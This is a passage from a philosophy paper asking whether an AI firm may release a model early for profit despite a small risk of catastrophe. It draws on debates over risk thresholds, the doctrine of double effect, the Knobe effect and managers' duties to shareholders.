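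Even if Amodei is right, his argument doesn't support releasing the model early in the release case. Selling a model before its safety work is finished doesn't show other firms how to build AI carefully. He also thinks a developer's willingness to hold back a worrying model helps make AI safer, so by his own reasoning the firm has a reason to wait.

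## Whether the duty not to harm covers small chances of catastrophe

Premise 3 is that the extra force of duties not to do harm carries over to imposing a risk of harm. It needs a separate defense because most of the examples that support premise 1 leave chance out. When the tram driver steers onto a track, whoever is working there dies, but in the release case, releasing early will almost certainly kill nobody.

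The two simplest ways of extending the duty to risks both fail. Forbidding any action that might kill someone would rule out driving a friend to the airport. If the duty covered only actions certain to kill, it would hardly ever apply, and a firm could release almost anything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, makes a similar point about criminal courts. If it is always wrong to punish the innocent and courts must be certain of guilt, they can never punish anybody, but everyone knows that courts accepting less than certainty will sooner or later punish innocent people.

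### A limit on acceptable risk

An obvious compromise is the threshold view, on which an act is wrong, however much good it would do, if its chance of killing an innocent person is above a certain level. Below that level, enough good can justify the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives 1 in 1,000 as an example. The risk from driving to the airport is well below that, so the view can permit it. But it is hard to explain why the limit should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 500 or 1 in 10,000.

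Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raise a more serious objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you can't be sure which kind either skier is. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 10 percent, and each skier has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. Then you may shoot either skier but not both, because shooting both carries an almost 12 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person.

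If we judged each shot separately to avoid this result, you could permissibly kill the skiers with two bullets but not with one, because hitting both with a single bullet would be one act with a 12 percent risk.

AI firms face the same problem because they release one model after another. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a firm makes twenty releases, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. Each release is within the limit, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1 percent (1 − 0.9995²⁰), ten times the limit. The firm could apply the limit to the whole series instead, but it would then need to know how many models it would ever release.

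### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty: a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold view by applying the limit to each potential victim separately. They argue that if the ban on killing exists because of what individuals are entitled to object to, we should ask how likely we are to wrong each skier. That chance is 6 percent, however many others we shoot. Putting someone else at risk too does not strengthen either skier's complaint, so we may shoot both.

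This answers the original case, but Huemer points out that the problem returns when someone endangers the same person repeatedly. AI firms do this. If each of the twenty releases had a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, each person's own risk of death would also rise to about 1 percent.

Huemer also objects that the view favors spreading danger over many people, even when somebody is almost certain to be harmed. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* discusses an example from David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbor, or in a river, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the limit lies between those two figures, the view implies that he should choose the river, although the chance that he will harm somebody is then nearly two-thirds.

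The release case is like the river case. If the event could strike anyone, each of the world's eight billion people has about a 1 in 800 million chance of dying from the release. Almost any limit that permits driving would also permit that risk. So the threshold view is least useful for the kind of danger that worries people about AI, a remote chance of a disaster with very many victims.

### Deriving a limit, or doing without one

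In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a limit from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of winning at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. The heads ticket has no advantage to offset this, so it would be irrational to prefer it.

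Tarsney applies the principle to someone who has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and that breaking one is worse than missing any pleasure. If the chance that she promised is 50 percent or more, painting dominates going to the game. If it is 49 percent, painting no longer dominates, because the game gives a slightly better chance than painting does of an outcome at least as good as a pleasant afternoon with no promise broken. The threshold of one half in this simple case therefore follows from the principle and is not an arbitrary choice.

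A limit of one half is far too high for killing. Tarsney admits that a judge shouldn't ignore a 49 percent chance that the defendant is innocent, and he treats the principle as a minimum that stricter principles could add to. He also notes that the limit can fall, even close to zero, when people are uncertain about enough other things that bear on their choice.

In the skiers case, Tarsney judges each choice separately and counts firing one bullet at both skiers as two choices. But if you can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice to judge. He therefore has to conclude that you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which he concedes is very counterintuitive. His approach also means never judging a firm's twenty releases as a series.

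Chad Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. If a moral theory must forbid some risky acts, permit others, and treat morally equivalent choices alike, it cannot use a fixed risk limit that ignores the alternatives, because people can combine enough permitted risks to exceed the limit. A fixed limit also fails when every option exceeds it, because it then forbids them all, even if one is clearly less wrong than the rest.

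A theory could instead tell people to maximize expected moral value, with a large penalty for wrongdoing. But Lee-Stronach shows that if each extra benefit adds the same amount of value, a large enough total will outweigh any wrong, so the theory could not ban killing absolutely.

Two kinds of theory pass all of Lee-Stronach's tests. The first ranks avoiding wrongdoing strictly above gaining benefits, which serve only to break ties. On this theory the firm must wait if waiting makes it even slightly less likely to kill anyone, but the same reasoning would forbid everyone from driving. The second caps how much benefits can count against wrongs. Suppose that no return to investors, however large, could matter more than a thousandth as much as killing a million people. Then no return could justify more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them, and smaller returns would justify only smaller chances.

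Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of doing good can depend on how one does it. If people could be happy only because someone was torturing a child, making them happy would have little or no moral value. The same may be true of profits from an act that kills people. The argument applies less clearly to the release case, where almost certainly nobody will die, because it would have to explain why a risk that came to nothing makes the profits less valuable.

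### Giving more weight to harm that one would do

Absolute bans cause much of this trouble, but premise 1 requires only that duties not to harm be harder to override. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar offers a simpler way to apply such a claim to risks. He multiplies the strength of each reason by the probability that it applies, so a 1 percent chance of killing someone counts a hundredth as much as killing them for certain. But he also thinks people have special reasons not to do harm themselves, beyond everyone's reasons to want less harm in the world.

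If this is right, premise 3 follows from premise 1 by multiplication. Suppose killing someone counts ten times as much as letting someone die. Then a 1 percent chance of killing someone counts ten times as much as a 1 percent chance of letting someone die.

Lazar rejects any probability threshold below which we could ignore a risk, because whether a risk fell below it would depend on how finely we divided the possibilities. He imagines a firefighter who is deciding whether to burn off dry brush and may ignore any possibility below 1 percent. The firefighter could divide "the wind changes" into more detailed possibilities until each was below 1 percent, then ignore them all. An AI firm could do the same with the risk of catastrophe by listing engineered viruses, attacks on power grids and every other kind of disaster separately.

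One objection is that multiplying by probability overlooks the wrong of endangering people who end up unharmed. Someone who recklessly endangers me has wronged me even if I come to no harm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a reason to doubt that we can evaluate a risky act just by averaging its possible outcomes. Lazar can partly answer this objection. He thinks a bigger risk of wronging someone shows them more disrespect, which makes the wrong worse if it occurs, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with a gamble that harms no one.

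Tarsney objects that Lazar's approach removes most of what distinguishes non-consequentialist theories from consequentialism. This objection seems too strong. An ordinary consequentialist gives a death the same weight whoever causes it, while on Lazar's approach it can be wrong for a firm to risk killing ten people even when taking the risk would save eleven.

### Toast and Russian roulette

Martin Smith thinks probability is only one kind of risk. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, knowing that there is a single bullet among them, and fires it at his sleeping neighbor for fun. The neighbor has a 1 in 600,000 chance of dying. Making toast could also kill the neighbor by starting a fire, though that is much less likely. But even if we added revolvers until the gun was less likely to kill him than the toaster, firing it would still be outrageous and making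 toast would still be fine.

McCarthy accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbor's rights, but he thinks the infringement is easy to justify. Martin Smith replies that a right means very little if a wish for toast can override it. Smith also does not think the difference between making toast and firing the revolver is that the man with the revolver wants to endanger somebody, since firing it just to win a slice of toast would be hardly any better.

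Smith's own explanation is that we have a right not to be exposed to harms that would be a normal result of what someone does. A result is normal in this sense if it needs no special explanation, whether or not it happens often. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so there is nothing to explain if it is in this one. But if making toast led to a neighbor's death, that would need a special explanation, covering the wiring, what caught fire, and why nobody raised the alarm.

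A catastrophe caused by an AI model could resemble either the bullet or the fire. If a firm's training methods sometimes produce a dangerous model and the firm can't tell when they have, a disaster would need no more explanation than the bullet. If several independent safeguards would all have to fail first, a disaster would need more explanation, as the fire does. On Smith's account, six months of safety work could therefore matter a great deal even if it made a disaster only slightly less probable.

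But his account can also be too lenient. Suppose a high fence keeps people away from the poisoned river, so anyone harmed must have climbed over it. Smith allows that dumping the chemical might then infringe nobody's rights, even if so many people were downstream that somebody would probably get hurt. An AI firm with hundreds of millions of users could be in a similar position. Smith notes that we could have rights against both kinds of risk, which would cover some of these cases.

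### The release case in numbers

We can use Lazar's approach to calculate how much premise 3 matters in the release case, where the expected number of deaths is ten. Suppose that avoiding a death is worth $10 million. Plain cost-benefit analysis, which ignores who causes the deaths, then weighs an expected loss of $100 million against a gain of $20 billion and favors release. It favors release until the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 in 500, where the 2,000 expected deaths, at $10 million each, exactly cancel the gain.

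If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 500, the firm should wait even if killing is no worse than letting die. The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm affects whether the firm should wait only when the chance is lower than that, and how much lower depends on how much extra weight we give to deaths the firm would cause.

| Weight of a death the firm causes, compared with one it fails to prevent | Chance of catastrophe above which it must wait | Expected deaths at that chance |
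|---|---|---|
| 1 (no asymmetry) | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |

So the firm could be right to release the model even if premise 3 is true. To show that it must wait, we need a weight of more than 200, which means giving up over $2 billion to avoid each expected death. Some people who believe in constraints would accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if someone may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, we could give killing 1,000 times the weight of letting die. But if killing were only a tenth worse than letting die, the limit would only fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 550.

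The asymmetry matters less for a larger disaster. If the event would kill all eight billion people, the firm should wait, on cost-benefit grounds alone, whenever the chance is above 1 in 4 million.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does a similar calculation for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight, but he isn't willing to rule out taking such a risk on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

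Häggström also discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson's figure is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would protect us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release had a 2 percent chance of ending humanity, we would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

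### Comparing the figures with what experts expect

All these calculations need a probability, but Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, doubts that people can usually find the right one. She imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and cause 365 serious accidents. On average, an hour's walk has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in serious harm. But the owner of a particular pit bull can't use that average to work out the risk of walking that dog. Burri concludes that whether an act is permissible shouldn't depend on a figure for its individual risk. AI firms can't calculate even an average, because nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes.

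The best substitute is to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to lead to catastrophe by 2030. Assuming that firms and governments took no further measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. The highest average estimate was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, followed by 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

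The experts also made estimates assuming that firms and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to about 12 percent, and none of the 24 estimates fell below 5 percent.

These figures are far above 1 in 500, but they cover the whole world over five years, while the release case concerns the danger that one firm could remove by waiting. The fall in the estimate for dangerous capabilities, about ten percentage points, is a closer comparison. If one firm's delay achieved a fiftieth of that fall, it would remove a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe. On these estimates, a large developer could plausibly find that cost-benefit analysis alone favors waiting.

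That comparison assumes that a catastrophe would kill a million people. The survey's definition also included losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to things like democracy. At $10 million per death, a loss of $100 billion equals only 10,000 deaths, so a 1 in 500 chance of it would be far from enough to make the firm wait. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believed, not as measured frequencies. Forecasting tournaments on much larger disasters, with around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

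If the experts are roughly right, the danger will often be great enough that the argument for safety holds without premise 3. The premise matters most to a firm that has good evidence that a model is quite safe and wants to know whether the model is safe enough.

### The paralysis argument

Some philosophers think premise 3 would forbid far more than dangerous AI. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that a constraint on doing harm would require people to do almost nothing. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* illustrates their reasoning with a drive to the grocery store, which slightly delays other people on the road. Some of those people will conceive at different moments, so different children will be born. Those children and their descendants will help and harm others for centuries.

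*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) quotes the core claim of the argument, that we have no more reason to expect the benefits to outweigh the harms than the reverse. If harms and benefits counted equally, they would cancel out. But suppose the drive eventually leads to a thousand serious harms and a thousand equally large benefits, and harms count twice as much. The benefits make up for only half of the harms, so the drive is as bad as causing 500 harms and no benefits. Almost anything else you might do has the same problem, so on this argument you should try to do as little as possible.

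According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, someone who wanted to avoid responsibility for the far future could freeze in place until they starved. Mogensen and MacAskill concede there may be a better way of merely allowing the future to happen, but they suspect it would be about as unattractive. Because the conclusion is absurd, they think it counts against the constraint.

A defender could reply that people are responsible only for harm they can foresee. Mogensen and MacAskill aren't persuaded. Someone who leaves a poisoned bottle in a supermarket can't foresee who will drink from it, but that doesn't excuse them. Lazar also thinks that if you kill someone in an accident you couldn't have foreseen, you have breached a duty to them, though you may be fully excused. A better reply may be that the driver doesn't do most of the distant harms, because they result from other people's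 free choices, though some result from accidents and diseases.

Charlotte Unruh discusses the argument in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). In her thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she defends the doctrine of doing and allowing with a new account of harm. She uses this account to assess how strong the moral reasons are against doing harm to generations in the distant future.

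Many of the distant victims would never have existed if you had stayed at home, so whether you harmed them depends on the definition of harm. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, your drive doesn't seem to have harmed them. But this definition would also excuse someone who buried toxic waste that poisoned people three hundred years later, if burying it had affected who was born. And under this definition your drive could still harm people who are already alive, one of whom might die next week because you delayed another driver.

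The paralysis argument remains a serious problem for premise 3, but it doesn't give a firm a reason to release a model early. If the firm took the argument literally, it would have to shut down. Releasing now and waiting six months will both affect who is born, and neither counts as doing nothing, but the firm can still compare them by the danger it knows about.

### Everyday risks

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that people who believe in constraints can't oppose developing artificial general intelligence without hypocrisy, because driving to work or giving someone the flu might also kill people. Decker adds that once people start arguing about which probabilities are acceptable, they have accepted consequentialism.

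Lazar's theory shows that the second claim is false, since a person can care about probabilities and still give extra weight to harm they would do themselves. The comparison with driving is harder to answer, because it rules out any simple ban on risking other people's lives. But the permission to drive doesn't extend to every risk. Burri quotes an example from James Lenman in which one man imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals by going for a drive in the country. Another man sets off small explosions in his kitchen for enjoyment, with a one-in-ten risk of killing his neighbors. Both take every care, but only the driver is permitted to continue.

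Driving also differs from the release case in who benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People whom drivers endanger usually also drive, take buses or buy food that came by truck. In the release case, most of the people at risk hold no shares, so they gain nothing from the $20 billion. The firm could defend an earlier release better if it also benefited the public, for instance through better medicine, but its defense would then rely on those benefits and not on investors' gains.

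Nobody has asked the public to consent to the risks of AI. Häggström compares AI developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, but the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that an AI firm couldn't get permission from every person on Earth, and that giving everyone a veto would have stopped most technological progress. He thinks firms should instead need democratic approval from well-informed voters, in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue.

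## Harm that a firm foresees but does not intend

A firm that releases a risky model can truthfully say that it isn't trying to hurt anyone. It wants to sell a useful product and make money, and it would prefer that the model weren't dangerous. According to the principle of double effect, harm that someone foresees as a side effect can be easier to justify than the same harm when the person intends it as a goal or as a means to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defense if he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

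The usual modern example compares a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who attacks a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the second bomber may go ahead, and an AI firm would like us to see the danger from its model in the same way, as harm it foresees but does not intend.

### The traditional conditions

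In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for doing something that has both a good and a bad effect. The first is that the action must be good in itself, or at least morally neutral. Selling access to software seems neutral. The same act doesn't sound neutral when described as exposing strangers to danger for money, but that description assumes an answer to the question the other conditions are supposed to settle.

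Next, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. Foot suggests checking this by asking what the agent would do if the bad effect didn't happen. If the man on the tram driver's track survived, the driver wouldn't get out and kill him with a crowbar. Likewise, if the model in the release case started a virus that failed to spread, the firm would do nothing to help it spread. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that anyone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The firm could sell a safer model in six months, but it would lose the extra $20 billion. Whether it meets this requirement therefore depends on whether the good effect is the model or the money.

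The bad effect also must not produce the good one. Foot compared the merchants who sold poisonous cooking oil with unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers need people to die, whereas the merchants would have made as much money if everyone had survived. The firm is like the merchants, since the deaths would not raise its share price. But this is a weak defense, because Foot thought that both groups were murderers and that supporters of double effect could agree.

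Mangan's last condition is that there be a proportionately serious reason for permitting the harm. Without it, a doctor could justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he intended only to relieve the pain. The merchants fail this condition because their only reason was to earn a living.

Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small. The rules of war that the Red Cross publishes similarly require armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and, where circumstances permit, to warn them before an attack. Six months of safety work is a precaution of this kind, so the firm can't use double effect to justify an early release unless $20 billion is more than it can reasonably be asked to give up.

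### Foot's gas case

Even an action that meets all of these conditions can seem wrong. Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas. Making it will inevitably send lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the hospital cannot move. The hospital doesn't want this patient to die, and his death would not help the five. It has no safer way to save them, and saving five lives would normally be a serious enough reason to accept one death. Yet Foot thinks the hospital must not make the gas, and she adds that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued.

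She contrasts this with a hospital that has one dose of a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it, while five others need only a fifth each. If the hospital treats the five, it foresees the other patient's death without intending it, just as in the gas case. But here most people think it acts rightly, so intention can't explain the difference. Foot argues that the fumes injure someone, while withholding the drug only fails to help the patient who needs it all. She had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but she decided that intention plays "only a quite subsidiary role" in our judgments about such cases.

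A defender of double effect can accept what Foot says about the gas. The principle may be only that intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm, and someone who believes this can also believe that both are harder to justify than allowing harm. Quinn defended both distinctions. But this reply doesn't help a firm whose model kills people, because the firm still has to justify killing them even if it didn't intend their deaths.

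Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, go further than Foot. They argue that if people have strong rights, intention hardly ever affects whether an act is permissible, because the act violates the victim's right either way. In one of their examples, the Nazis invade England with Jewish children strapped to the front of their tanks. The children will die wherever the shells hit, but the British gunners have the best chance of stopping the tanks if they aim at the children's heads, which cover a weak point in the armor. Kershnar and Kelly think that if the gunners may fire at all, they may aim at the heads, even though this uses the children as targets.

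They also point out that intentional harm can become permissible if the victim consents. Consent changes neither the harm nor the intention, so they infer that the original objection must have been about the victim's rights. In the release case, the people at risk have not consented, and the firm's good intentions don't change that, though they may still affect how harshly we should judge its managers. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks intentions show what was wrong with someone's reasoning but don't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

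### Using the public as a means

Another difficulty for double effect is deciding exactly what someone intends. Foot describes a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. If they used it on him, it would be ridiculous to claim that they didn't intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". But it is hard to say how close a harm must be to a person's aim before it counts as intended. McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if we read people's intentions narrowly enough, the principle will permit almost anything.

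Quinn revised the principle to avoid this problem. He distinguished harmful direct agency, in which someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, from indirect agency, in which the victims play no such part. Agency can be direct even if the harm itself isn't useful. The explorers need the fat man's body out of the way, and removing it kills him, so their agency is direct whether or not they also need him dead. Quinn thought that direct agency could be justified, but that it required a larger benefit than indirect agency because it treats the victim as available for one's own purposes.

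An ordinary release seems to be a case of indirect agency. The people whom the virus might kill play no part in the firm's plan, and its investors would be just as rich if no virus could reach those people.

Suppose a firm can't tell in its laboratory whether a model's safeguards work, so it releases the model to find out. If three months pass without a disaster, it will conclude that the model is safe. Those months are evidence only because real people were in danger during them. The firm has therefore involved the public in its test, and any resulting deaths would come from what Quinn calls direct agency. On his view, such a release is harder to justify than an equally dangerous one made only for money.

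The firm might reply that it only wants to see how the model behaves and would gladly run the same test in a sealed simulation of the internet. This is a good reply for some kinds of testing. For example, a firm that reads users' conversations for signs of misuse learns from its users, and the people an attack might reach contribute nothing to the test. The reply is much weaker if the firm cites the absence of deaths as evidence of safety, because that evidence depends on exposing those people to the risk.

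Deliberately exposing someone to danger isn't always wrong, though. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient intends to expose her to the risks of surgery because he hopes to save her that way. A parent may throw a child from a burning building for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these cases to criticize double effect, because both count as direct agency and the principle doesn't explain why they are permissible. An obvious explanation is that the patient and the child are better off taking the risk. The firm could say the same about a live test only if the test made the people it endangered safer.

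### Knobe's chairman

Double effect also requires us to work out what someone intended before we decide whether they acted wrongly. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) suggests that people often work in the opposite order. In an experiment, Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story set in a company. In the half of the story that was the same for everyone, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits, and the chairman approves it because he wants to make as much money as possible.

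Knobe randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group read that the program would also harm the environment, and the other read that it would help the environment. In both versions, the chairman said he didn't care at all about the environmental effect, which then occurred as predicted. In the first group, 82 percent said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23 percent of the second group said he intentionally helped it.

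Knobe then tried a military story on 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. When he put the soldiers in danger, 77 percent said he did so intentionally, compared with 30 percent when he took them out of it. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

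Knobe concluded that people's moral views influence what they call intentional. If so, we can't safely use our sense of what a person intended to explain why the person acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who saves a rare wildflower by diverting a runaway tram onto a track where a man is working. People may be tempted to say that this person intended the man's death, although they wouldn't say so about someone who diverted the tram to save five people. The man's death doesn't help to save the flower or the five people.

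Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Adams and Steadman accept that people use "intentionally" this way, as Knobe notes in a reply to them, but they think the answers may reflect further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes. Nadelhoffer and Alicke think the participants are making some kind of mistake, but McCann disagrees. McGuire (2014) argues that the result is an artifact of the experiment, because people may use these concepts differently outside hypothetical stories.

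The result has held up well in most replications. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 published findings, including Knobe's, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of their 125 samples. According to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, responses to the two versions of Knobe's story differed somewhat more than in the original study. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 percent said he intentionally harmed the environment in one version, and 7.5 percent said he intentionally helped it in the other.

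In the German sample, the effect was stronger among people in managerial jobs and weaker among first-generation immigrants. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, tested 16 stories on 416 university students and didn't find Knobe's pattern in any of the stories. Only 26 students read each story, but groups of that size should usually be enough to show a difference as large as Knobe's. The effect may therefore depend on culture or on how researchers write the stories.

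None of this refutes double effect, because its defenders can define intention more strictly than most people do. The chairman wants the damage neither for its own sake nor as a means to profit, so by the philosophers' definition he doesn't intend it, even if the people surveyed in the park would say he does. The experiment is a bigger problem for double effect in cases like the explorers' dynamite, where the definition gives no clear answer and people have to rely on their judgment. It also doesn't show how people would judge an AI firm that worried about a remote danger, since the chairman knew the damage would happen and didn't care.

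### Which benefits can offset the danger

Whether the firm has a proportionate reason for an early release depends on what we may weigh against the danger. Peter Cataldo lists factors that Catholic writers consider, including how bad the harm is, how certain it is and how far it depends on the act. The low probability of harm favors the firm, but the number of possible deaths counts against it. Cataldo's list leaves open whether investors' money can count as a reason at all. Critics of double effect complain that the requirement of proportion is so vague that other moral principles end up determining whether an act is permissible.

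Money is the only benefit in the firm's argument for release, so the firm has no case if money doesn't count. If money counts like any other good, the case is easy to make, because plain cost-benefit analysis favors release.

Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, turn to double effect partly because laws don't cover every way companies can harm people. Manuel Velasquez and F. Neil Brady had already applied it to drug companies and concluded that a company may sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives. Lawrence Masek objects in *The Doctrine of Double Effect, Deadly Drugs, and Business Ethics* that this would also forbid the sale of cars and alcohol. He thinks free markets are often the best way to compare a product's good and bad effects. Patrick Tully criticized Masek's view as too permissive, and Masek defended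 it in *Deadly Drugs and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2006).

Masek's appeal to markets is most convincing when the buyer bears the danger. Someone with severe migraines can decide whether relief is worth a small chance of dying, and what she is willing to pay reflects that decision. The people the model might kill make no such decision. The firm's share price reflects what investors expect customers to pay, and it reflects the danger to strangers only to the extent that investors expect it to hurt the firm.

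Counting only benefits to the people at risk seems too strict when the risk is small, though it would explain why the hospital may not make the gas, since the patient who breathes the fumes gets nothing in return. An ambulance driver who speeds through traffic, for example, puts pedestrians in slight danger for somebody else's sake, and most people think this is acceptable. If an early release would help hospitals save patients, those patients' lives should count in its favor, although premise 1 implies that saving them must do considerably more good than the danger does harm.

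Money is harder to defend as a reason. According to *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, a job or medical study with significant physical risk must have some social value beyond satisfying ordinary preferences, including the preference for money. If the job has no such value and a worker takes the risk only for pay, the risk becomes a means to a financial end. The risk in an ordinary release is only a side effect, so this argument doesn't easily rule out profit as a reason for the release, even though profits for other people seem a weaker justification than a volunteer's own pay. Many people will also think, contrary to the paper, that adults may risk their own safety for money.

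A stronger reason for doubt is that the same profit can come from different sources. Suppose investors would gain the $20 billion because customers would get something valuable six months sooner. Then the customers' benefit may help to justify the release. But if we count its full value to them, we can't also add all of the profit, because the profit comes out of what they pay. Now suppose the firm would gain the $20 billion by taking customers from a rival whose model is just as good and safe. The firm's investors would gain roughly what the rival's investors lost, and nobody else would get anything in return for the danger.

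Investors' gains still matter somewhat, since some investors are ordinary people saving for retirement. But an outsider has no reason to care more about this firm's investors than about a rival's. The firm's managers may think they have one, because they work for the firm's investors.

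## What a firm owes its investors, and whether it can justify risk to strangers

Working for someone changes what you owe them. A manager who secretly used the firm's profits to pay a stranger's hospital bills would wrong the investors, even if the stranger needed the money far more. According to Premise 4, managers have special duties to investors, but these duties cannot justify harming outsiders. Whether that is right depends partly on where the duties come from, because the source of a duty often limits what it can require.

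### Three sources of the duty

Mejia lists many reasons scholars have given for thinking managers should serve shareholders. Three of them would make this a duty to the shareholders themselves: a promise, the trust shareholders place in managers, and ownership.

A firm may make an implicit promise when it sells shares. Hughes (2019), in *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, imagines a company that presents itself to investors as a profit-seeking business that will put their interests ahead of other people's as far as morality permits. Such a company has promised to pursue profit in general, but not to do wrong for the sake of it. So if releasing an AI model early would be wrong, waiting breaks no promise. A firm can also promise less. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation can find out beforehand that its directors must balance returns against other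 interests, so they have little ground for complaint when the directors do so.

Investors also have to trust managers, who control the business and know much more about it. Alexei Marcoux, whom Mejia cites, thinks this vulnerability makes managers fiduciaries. It gives managers a good reason not to enrich themselves at investors' expense, but it doesn't justify enriching investors at anyone else's. In some ways the public is more vulnerable than investors, because a worried investor can sell the shares, while the people a virus might reach cannot opt out.

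In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) treats executives as employees of the people who own the business. Mejia notes that this is not quite ownership in the usual sense. But even ordinary ownership, which gives people a say over how others use their property, doesn't include a right to injure people with it. A car's owner, for example, can't tell a chauffeur to drive it through a crowd.

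Hughes argues that a duty to put shareholders first can't rest on the general good, so it has to rest on a constraint, a rule against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would do more good. He borrows an example from Peter Unger, in which a wealth manager could secretly take money from a billionaire and save lives by giving it to an efficient charity. If only the total good mattered, the manager should do it. Anyone who thinks the manager must leave the money alone already accepts a constraint. It would be strange to accept one that protects a billionaire's savings but not one that protects strangers' lives.

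A consequentialist could still defend loyalty to shareholders as a useful general rule. Michael Jensen argues that firms benefit society by maximizing their value, but his argument applies only where there are no monopolies and firms impose no harm or risk on outsiders. A firm that endangers the public doesn't meet that condition, so the rule would need an exception in the case where the firm wants to rely on it.

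### Whether breaking a promise is like doing harm

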